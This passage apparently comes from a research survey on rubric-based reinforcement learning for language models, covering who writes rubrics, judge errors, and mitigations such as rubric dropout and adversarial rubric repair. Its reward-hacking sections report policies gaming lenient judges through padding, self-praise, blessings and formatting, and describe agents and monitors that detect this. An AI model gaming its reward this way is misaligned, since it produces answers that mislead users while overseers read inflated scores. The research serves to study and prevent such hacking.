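The last two rows show small models that Chen and colleagues trained to write rubrics. The models first learned from generated examples, most of them from Li and colleagues' RubricHub. Each model then wrote eight rubrics for a prompt, and another model wrote an answer to fit each rubric. A rubric earned a high reward if its answer also did well under the other rubrics. This method needs no human labels, but the reward can't reveal an omission that all eight rubrics share, and rubrics by the same model may well share omissions. The survey reports such a pattern from GER-Eval, a study that found that a model's rubrics are consistent with one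 another but differ a good deal from those of other models.

Models have made little progress on the misleading pairs of *RubricBench*. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% with rubrics it wrote itself, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro in the original study. It did slightly better without a rubric, at 61.1%. Developers have since released stronger models, which might do better.

### What human starting material adds

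The prompt may leave out some of what a model needs to write a good rubric. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) found that, for grading students' short answers, replacing human rubrics with generated ones didn't consistently preserve accuracy, even though the generated ones had more examples and spelled out the differences between levels. The paper suggests that the model didn't know what the question was meant to teach. A small seed could supply that kind of intention once for many prompts.

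*RubricBench* offers thin support for the seed view. The evidence is CheckEval, the method that starts from human-curated criteria. It recovered the most human criteria, but its lead over OpenRubrics was modest and didn't produce better judgments. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, CheckEval picked the better answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 57.8% for OpenRubrics. It was ahead only on the safety pairs, 38.8% to 31.3%, a difference of about six pairs. These results fit the idea that people's starting criteria help where a model wouldn't think of the issue by itself, but they don't prove it.

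*Aligning Autoresearch* adds that rubrics learned from expert writing depend on the quality of that writing. Meta's researchers found that their learned rubrics favoured human papers over a model's versions most strongly when the human papers were well written. They expect the procedure to find no useful rubric when the examples are poor and the model is strong.

The best result for a seed comes from Sun and colleagues, who used about 36,600 existing preference labels instead of written criteria. A model compares the two answers in each pair and proposes criteria that tell them apart. These go into a shared bank, so new prompts don't need new rubrics. For each prompt x, a small network picks six criteria from the bank, and this formula compares answers A and B:

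F = Σ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ

Here zᵢ indicates which answer criterion i favours and how strongly, wᵢ is the criterion's overall weight, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the prompt. If F is positive, A wins. The preference labels determine the weights and the relevance scores.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method scored 82.8% on the benchmark, against 59.0% for the judge's own rubrics and 83.1% for the human ones. However, most of the gain came from the weights. When Sun and colleagues weighted the same six criteria equally, accuracy was only 64.3%. This suggests that models are better at proposing relevant criteria than at weighting them.

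Although the method nearly tied with the human rubrics, the two disagreed on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. The benchmark also takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, which supplied the training labels. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the bank could still reflect the preferences of the same annotators. On three other benchmarks, where the judge already did well without a rubric, the average was 87.2% with the bank and 87.0% without it. Sun and colleagues haven't yet trained a policy with the bank.

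Safety remained the weak point, with the bank scoring 83.8% on those pairs and the human rubrics 92.5%. The training labels covered general questions, programming, science and several languages but had no separate safety category, so the model had few chances to find the criteria that matter for safety.

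## Reward hacking under rubric rewards

Tests such as *RubricBench* use a fixed set of answers, but during training the policy keeps generating new ones, and GRPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. A rubric can therefore rank ordinary answers correctly and still fail once the policy produces answers that the rubric ranks too high.

A sceptic could conclude that who writes the rubric matters less than it seems, because every rubric is incomplete and a model trained for long enough will learn to exploit what it leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give a good reason to think so in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Physicians and language models alike can list the facts, warnings and headings that an answer should contain much more easily than they can list all the ways in which it can be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false.

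Researchers look for reward hacking by comparing the score used in training, the proxy score, with a gold score from a source they trust more. The two scores can diverge because the judge marks criteria as met when they aren't, or because the rubric omits something important. A better judge makes fewer marking mistakes, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

### Credit for unmet criteria

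Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics, all written by language models, came from Li and colleagues' RubricHub. In each domain, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's must come from the judging.

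On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both domains. GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its mistakes were in the answer's favor. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

To follow the problem through training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had only just begun to credit. Every 25 steps they computed:

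exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. A rate of 65% means the whole panel rejects 65% of the newly credited weight.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science | Best HealthBench score | HealthBench score at step 450 |
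|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% | 31.9 | 31.6 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel's score for the medical policy fell from 0.379 at step 350 to 0.360 at step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. This drop suggests that the rising rate wasn't only a result of the policy running out of real improvements, which would have left errors as a larger share of the remaining gains. The HealthBench score also fell, from an earlier peak, but finished well above the untrained model's 21.4. By the published scores, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper says a quarter.

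Using larger policies did not reduce exploitation. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The stronger judge reduced the problem without removing it, though some of the remaining rejections may be the panel's mistakes. Medical and science experts had graded a separate set of answers, and GPT-OSS-120B matched their grades about as well as the panel members did.

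Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge went wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and sorted the descriptions into types. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied, or a claim without the explanation the criterion required. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

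Whoever writes the rubric can prevent some of these mistakes. The most common single failure, at 33%, was overlooking one half of a two-part criterion, and splitting the criterion in two would prevent this. Li and colleagues' principles already require each criterion to test one thing, so the rubric-writing model evidently didn't always follow them.

A developer also has to know when to stop training, and three frontier models are expensive to consult at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They show the rubric to the policy, let it write ten answers per prompt, and measure how much less likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

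Δ = average of [ log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt, rubric) ]

The logarithms are averages per token. Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run. The untrained model met about 75% of the medical criteria when it could read them, while the policy trained under GPT-4o-mini never got above 38% without seeing them. The policy could already write most of the required content, so not knowing the criteria accounted for much of its shortfall.

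### Biases that a policy can learn

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examine how a policy finds a judge's weaknesses. They treat the judge's score J as a sum:

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. Noise raises some scores and lowers others, so it slows learning without pushing the policy in any one direction. A bias favours the same feature every time, and the policy can learn to produce that feature. Under this definition, hacking means the average of B rises during training while average quality stays level or falls.

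In ordinary training no one can observe B or r_true separately. The researchers therefore built an environment called CHERRL, in which they add a bias of their own. One judge grades the answer against the rubric, and a second checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The policy's reward is:

J_biased = J_unbiased + αb

The bonus b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. If the rubric score runs from 0 to 1, a mediocre answer that scores 0.5 and has the feature gets a reward of 1.0, more than an excellent answer that scores 0.9 without it.

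Wang and colleagues tested four features when training Qwen3-4B: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the model's own answer, and a fixed format. They tried each on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They date the start of hacking to the step where the biased and unbiased scores have clearly separated and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

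| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how often the feature occurred in good answers compared with the rest during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. In both datasets, hacking started later where the ratio was lower. A plausible explanation is that training reinforces good answers along with whatever features they have, so a feature that is rare in good answers takes longer to spread. The evidence comes from only six runs, but if the pattern holds, developers should worry first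 about biases that are more common in good answers.

Once a habit appeared, it seemed to spread more slowly if it was harder for the model to produce. The fixed format was the only feature that spread slowly. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced it 66% of the time, and the other features at least 95% of the time.

The physicians' rubrics gave no protection in three of the four HealthBench runs. This was nearly inevitable, because the researchers added the bonus to the rubric score, but it confirms that good criteria can't make up for a strongly biased judge. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without an added bias. It scored 44.4 after training with a bonus for particular words, 43.2 with one for blessings, and only 36.1 with one for self-praise. The problem isn't limited to artificial setups, since He and colleagues' policy learned to praise its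 own answers without a planted bonus.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for hacking. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses which habit has spread, counts how often the habit occurs, and narrows down when the change began. Across the six hacked runs, its best version's estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. Versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, were off by 33 to 70 steps, and two simpler monitors that check each step in isolation failed to detect hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

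### Faults that no criterion mentions

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for gaps in the rubrics using the medical policy trained under the stronger judge. The panel of three models compared the policy's answers to 500 prompts with those of the untrained model. When the panel had the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

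They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubrics.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The overall rating fell after training with either judge, but it fell less with the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

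The reversal is striking, but the panel did have some written standards. Its instructions for the second comparison list five qualities, including conciseness and relevance. They also say that an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. That description matches the trained policy's faults fairly closely, so less pointed instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. It would also be good to know what clinicians thought of the answers.

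Factual correctness seems to have dropped mainly because the policy wrote more. As the policy met more of the criteria that require content, it made more claims, both true and false, but the share of false claims hardly changed. The rating scale counts errors regardless of how many true claims surround them. Patients who read the answers would still see the extra errors.

The rubrics gave the policy a strong incentive to write more. A model sorted 12,956 criteria by what they check. By weight, 90.2% rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that were satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and these are also about the easiest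 thing to add. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. Testing whether the balance of criteria caused these changes would require rebalancing the rubrics and training again.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints a medical rubric from RubricHub that makes the explanation easy to believe. The prompt asks for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence could answer it by saying that the children are mostly between one and four years old. The rubric has 16 criteria. One requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", another a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and another the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Two synonyms for the injury must each appear at least twice. Two criteria call for a brief answer that keeps to the age range, but the others make that almost impossible.

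A physician would be unlikely to write this rubric. Some of its demands probably come from the step that makes RubricHub's criteria harder, and the lack of penalties for mistakes may have made the imbalance worse.

Physicians' rubrics also favor presence criteria, but less strongly. In HealthBench, presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight, and criteria about errors and unwanted content carry 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench's prompts. The figures below exclude ties and use the panel's majority vote.

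| Prompts and rubrics | Trained policy preferred, with rubric | Untrained model preferred, without rubric | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, written by models | 86% | 82% | −1.02 |
| HealthBench, written by physicians | 68% | 57% | −0.24 |

Both kinds of rubric favoured a policy that the panel liked less when it judged without rubrics, but the disagreement was much milder with the physicians' rubrics. That is some evidence that who writes the rubrics matters. However, the policy had trained on RubricHub in both cases, so it had no opportunity to learn to exploit gaps in the physicians' criteria. Its answers had also lengthened less on HealthBench, where they grew by a factor of 1.7. Gunjal and colleagues did train a policy on HealthBench's rubrics, but they had no separate judge to check it for hacking.

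### Why the highest scores matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use a standard result about reinforcement learning to work out which scoring errors do the most harm. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

maximise average of r − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the trained policy, π₀ the original model, and KL a measure of how far apart their probabilities are. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is:

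π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Each answer y has its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When β is small, even a slightly higher reward makes an answer much more likely.

Suppose a model can give three answers. A mediocre one has a probability of 0.90 and a true quality of 0.5. A good one has a probability of 0.09 and a quality of 0.8. The third has a probability of 0.01 and a quality of 0.3, but it meets every criterion as written. The judge scores the first two correctly and gives the third 1.0.

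| β | Mediocre answer | Good answer | Flawed answer | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.525 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 28% | 9% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 43% | 35% | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 14% | 86% | 0.97 | 0.37 |

At first, training helps because the policy gives the good answer more often. Then the flawed answer takes over. At β = 0.05, its lead of 0.2 multiplies its odds relative to the good answer by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55. The proxy score rises to 0.97, so a developer who watched only that score would think training was going very well. A test on ordinary answers might not have revealed the error either, because the original model gives the flawed answer only once in a hundred attempts.

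An error about a low-scoring answer is much less harmful. Suppose the judge correctly gives the flawed answer 0.3 but gives the mediocre one 0.1 instead of the 0.5 it deserves. At β = 0.05, the policy then produces the good answer almost every time, and the mean true quality is 0.80.

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version. They assume that the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A function f turns true quality into proxy scores, which have the same even spread. The trained policy's average quality is then:

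∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / [ β(exp(1/β) − 1) ]

The term f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of answers with proxy score u, and the exponential is the weight those answers receive. If β is 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the total weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%. In their calculations, a reward that ranked only the best 10% of answers correctly still came close to the best possible result once the policy had moved a moderate distance from the original model.

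The proof assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal scores, which is false when real judges reward flattery or a familiar format. The formula also describes the result of training to completion. Developers usually stop well before that, so in practice training longer has roughly the same effect as lowering β. With these limitations, the theory explains why proxy and gold scores so often rise together before diverging.

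### Refining rubrics on excellent answers

If the top of the scale matters most, a rubric has to separate excellent answers from very good ones. The policy rarely writes either at the start of training. Zhang and colleagues therefore collect answers from stronger models and refine each rubric in a loop:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. A judge scores all the collected answers with it.
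3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric so that it can tell them apart.
4. The loop returns to step 2 with the new rubric.

One medical prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers identify a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20 under the first rubric. The revised rubric adds a criterion for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentions. The scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

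The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different versions of the rubrics. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last version of the rubrics drew on 16 models. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Health rubrics | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4 | 29.1 |
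| Refined on one great pair | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 34.4 | 35.1 |

A preference reward model trained on the policy's own answers led to a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 30.4, so the unrefined rubrics did no better than this older method. Refinement raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance and from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts.

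GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both tasks to avoid a mismatch between two models' preferences, but the win rates therefore partly measure how well a policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gain is better evidence because physicians wrote its criteria.

In longer runs, policies trained with unrefined rubrics, or rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Refining on four great and diverse pairs delayed the decline until late in training. Even the refined rubrics were weak at comparing top answers, where the theory says accuracy matters most. On pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the unrefined rubrics picked the better answer 40.3% of the time, counting ties as errors. Rubrics refined on four great pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone did best, at 49.2%. Those refined on four great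 and diverse pairs scored 47.9% but produced a better policy, so accuracy on top answers can't fully explain policy performance.

Comparing two excellent answers is also a limited source of new criteria. It mostly reveals something useful that one answer contains and the other lacks, which leads to another presence criterion. New penalties and prohibitions came more often from pairs of merely good answers (56.5%) than from pairs of excellent ones (43.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro is also unlikely to use the tricks that a policy discovers when trained against a weak judge, so the rubric writer can learn little about those tricks from its answers.

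### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric as it is and changes how much of it counts at any moment. At each training step, a random part of the criteria doesn't count towards the reward. The name comes from a common technique that switches off random units in a neural network so that the network can't depend on any one of them. With mₖ equal to 1 for a criterion that counts and 0 for one that doesn't, the reward is:

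r = Σ mₖwₖcₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

At least three criteria always remain, and all 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same selection because GRPO compares them with one another. A template that satisfies "well organised" on every prompt now earns that reward only when the criterion is kept. An answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its lead under any selection.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, supplied the gold score. Every 20 steps, both models graded the policy on separate prompts from the hard subset of HealthBench and from ResearchQA. Without dropout, the gold score of the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak, and by the end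 every answer hit the length limit.

The gold scores below are averages over steps 400 to 600. "Undeserved credit" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

| 8-billion-parameter policy | Best gold score | Late gold score | Undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine, half the criteria hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
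| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science, half the criteria hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. The best scores with and without dropout are fairly close, so a developer who knew when to stop training could get most of the benefit without dropout. Hiding 60% of the criteria made the late medical score slightly worse than using the full rubric, presumably because too little of the standard was left. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers also did worse, at 27.0, perhaps because the policy is often exploiting those same criteria.

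Generated rubrics often contain redundant criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding each group together. This added 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the largest policy.

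These medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Almost every result comes from a single run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with ordinary dropout, and its late gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the 2-point gain in the table. Their comparison for grouped criteria uses the second run, where grouping leads by 2.8 points, but in the earlier pair of runs grouping trails by 1.1 points. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

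Claude applied the evaluation rubrics as written, so the gold score can show whether a response really meets a criterion but not whether the rubric omits an important one. Dropout cannot add a missing criterion.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find missing criteria before the policy can exploit the gaps. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a model-written rubric and alternates between attack and repair. To attack the rubric, a model writes a deliberately bad answer that should still pass every criterion. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that its fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewing model agrees that the valid criteria are intact. The process runs for at most seven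 rounds and stops sooner if several in a row produce no accepted revision.

In a simple example, the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" The first rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that says Paris is in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. This is an improvement, but it also illustrates the sceptic's argument, because the next answer could get the city's population wrong and still get full marks. A general criterion against factual errors would cover both errors, provided the judge can spot them.

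The system can also help a weak judge apply the rubric correctly. If a bad answer passes because the judge misread a vague criterion, the repair model can make the criterion more explicit. So the loop may reduce both kinds of hacking, at least for the judge it was built around.

*Rubric Armor* reports how often each method's rubrics picked the better of two answers, averaged over nine test sets. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the rubrics in this comparison.

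| How the model wrote the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| In one pass | 70.1 |
| Attacker describes a fault but writes no answer | 71.7 |
| Attacker writes an answer without a deliberate fault | 72.8 |
| Refinement on excellent answers, as in *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0 |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1 |

The two weaker variants suggest that the attack has to produce an actual bad answer. Asking a model what might be wrong with its rubric helps much less, which fits the earlier finding in *Rubrics on Trial* that models are poor at spotting bad criteria by reading them. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals (an average of 4.66 criteria on JudgeBench, up from 4.36), so the gain came from better criteria, not a longer list.

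The researchers then trained three small Qwen models on rubrics for 2,000 prompts from real conversations. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. The two exceptions were both with Qwen2.5-7B, where the rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* led slightly on AlpacaEval, by 40.0 to 39.6, and on Arena-Hard. RubricArmor led on AlpacaEval by 33.6 to 31.9 when scores were adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard when they were adjusted for style. Its policies seem to have relied less on length and formatting, the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The paper reasonably calls this indirect evidence against hacking. Direct evidence would be a long training run in which the proxy and gold scores did not diverge.

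The attacker can also find only the faults it can think of. In the main experiments, the same Gemini model is the attacker, repairer and reviewer, and also confirms the faults, so it may miss the same things in every role. A policy in training can find faults the attacker misses, because it makes hundreds of thousands of attempts and doesn't need to understand why one worked. For that reason, some researchers prefer to revise the rubric while the policy trains.

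The method doesn't require a model to write the first draft of a rubric, so an attacker could target HealthBench's physician-written rubrics just as easily. That would be a fairly cheap test of the sceptical view. If attacks succeeded about as often as they do against generated rubrics, authorship would matter little for this kind of hacking. If they succeeded much less often, paying physicians would have bought resistance to hacking, which the usual accuracy tests don't measure.

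## Whether rubrics must change during training

Researchers give two reasons for revising rubrics during training. As the policy improves, all its answers meet certain criteria, which then no longer separate better answers from worse ones. The policy also develops faults that the original rubrics don't cover. If rubrics have to keep changing, experts can't finish writing them before training starts, however good their criteria are.

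### Criteria that every answer meets

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the sodium bicarbonate question, and the rubric has three equally weighted criteria. All four answers state the dose, two explain why treatment starts with a partial correction, and one warns about overcorrection.

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Reward without the dose criterion | GRPO advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
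| A | Dose, explanation, warning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| B | Dose, explanation | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | Dose | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.90 |
| D | Dose | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.90 |

The dose criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. In general, an answer's distance from the mean is:

rᵢ − r̄ = Σ wⱼ(cᵢⱼ − pⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the group that meets criterion j. If every answer meets it, cᵢⱼ and pⱼ are both 1 and the term is zero. The criterion's weight still counts in the denominator, which shrinks the differences between rewards, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which has shrunk by the same factor. The criterion would matter only if a developer left out that division. *CriPO* (2026) points out that criteria no answer meets also give no signal.

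When only one criterion still varies, its weight also cancels out, so an optional criterion worth 0.3 points produces the same advantages as an essential one worth 10. Late in training, a trivial criterion, or the judge's inconsistency in scoring it, can therefore determine the whole update for a prompt.

This loss of signal is common. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group, depending on the dataset and policy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that when all the answers in a group had the same score, it was almost always because every answer fully met the rubric. But this depends on how hard the rubric is, since one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policies never met more than 38% of its criteria.

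A criterion that every answer meets still works as a safeguard. If an answer later leaves out the dose, the criterion immediately provides a signal again. A policy that meets the whole rubric has done what the rubric's author wanted, so the lost signal is a reason to change the rubric only if a good answer needs something that the rubric doesn't mention.

### Changing only the weights

The most cautious methods keep the criteria and change their weights. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a criterion's importance in the final answer from its usefulness for training the current policy. Its method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for evaluation. During training, it gives extra weight to criteria that tell the policy's current answers apart, while preserving the balance between categories of criteria.

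*RuACT* (2026) uses a simplified version of this idea as a baseline. It multiplies each criterion's weight by:

aⱼ = 1 + 4η pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), with η = 0.5

The factor is 1.5 when half the answers meet the criterion and 1 when all or none do. In the example above, the explanation's weight rises to 1.5 and the warning's to about 1.38. The advantages hardly change, becoming 1.49, 0.34, −0.91 and −0.91. The criteria that every answer meets already had no effect on the advantages, so reweighting only changes the relative influence of the others. Because the factor is at most 1.5, reweighting can reverse the order of two criteria only if their original weights are fairly close. POW3R itself may change the weights more than this.

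Tyagi and colleagues compared POW3R with ordinary GRPO on the same rubrics, using three base models and two datasets, one of which included images. POW3R did better in 24 of 30 comparisons, on measures that included the average rubric score and the share of answers meeting every required criterion. It also reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps, which saves a good deal of judging but doesn't show that POW3R reaches a higher plateau.

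When Yazdani and colleagues independently tested POW3R by training Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets, it averaged only 0.9 points more than ordinary GRPO. This kind of reweighting can also favour criteria that the policy is exploiting, which may be why a similar method did slightly worse than the full rubric in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments.

*CompoWorld* (2026), which trains general-purpose agents, instead gives more weight to criteria that fewer answers meet. Each weight is proportional to λ + (1 − pⱼ), where λ is a constant. This focuses training on what the policy still gets wrong, although it can't help with a criterion that no answer meets. It also gives more weight to criteria that are rarely met because they are unreasonable.

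### Weights from item response theory

The method of Yazdani and colleagues leaves human weights out of the training reward altogether. Its model from educational testing assumes that an answer of quality z meets criterion j with probability:

P = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, and aⱼ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts, with a prior that pulls it towards zero.

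Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1, and the prior is standard normal. An answer that misses only the hardest criterion gets a quality of about 0.34, and one that misses only the easiest gets about 0.25. An equally weighted average would give both 0.67. In this model, failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of a poor answer than failing a hard one, which seems sensible.

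A small network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and learns from the new verdicts after every policy step. On Qwen3.5-4B, the full method averaged 1.7 points more than ordinary GRPO. When the network was frozen before policy training, the gain was 1.2 points, so continual updating added only 0.5. With two other base models, the full method scored about the same as ordinary GRPO (0.2 points lower with one and 0.1 higher with the other). Yazdani and colleagues ran each condition once.

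The model also assumes that every criterion measures the same underlying quality. A warning about a rare drug interaction may have little to do with how good the rest of the answer is, so the model could give it a low discrimination and hardly any influence, even if a physician had given it the highest weight. The trained policy also scored 1.7 points higher when Yazdani and colleagues graded it with the original weights, so this did no visible harm on average. But an average could hide a loss on a few rare criteria.

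### Adding criteria to a human rubric

New weights can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore add criteria while the policy trains. At each step, their method does the following for every prompt:

1. Sample eight answers from the current policy and eight from a control model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
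2. Show o3-mini the answers in pairs, along with the existing rubric, and ask for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. Turn these differences into weighted criteria and merge the duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. Score the answers on the original and new criteria together, then update the policy.

People wrote the original criteria for 1,500 general prompts and 1,864 expert problems in science and mathematics. Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on other prompts, using human-written rubrics without the added criteria.

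| Training reward | General rubrics | Expert rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Fixed rubrics by o3-mini | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

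In the last row, the control model is the policy from the previous step. Adding criteria from pairs raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over fixed human rubrics. The gain fell to 2.4 points after adjustment for length, so longer answers probably produced much of the 8.6-point gain. The gains on the human-written test rubrics were 2.2 and 2.3 points.

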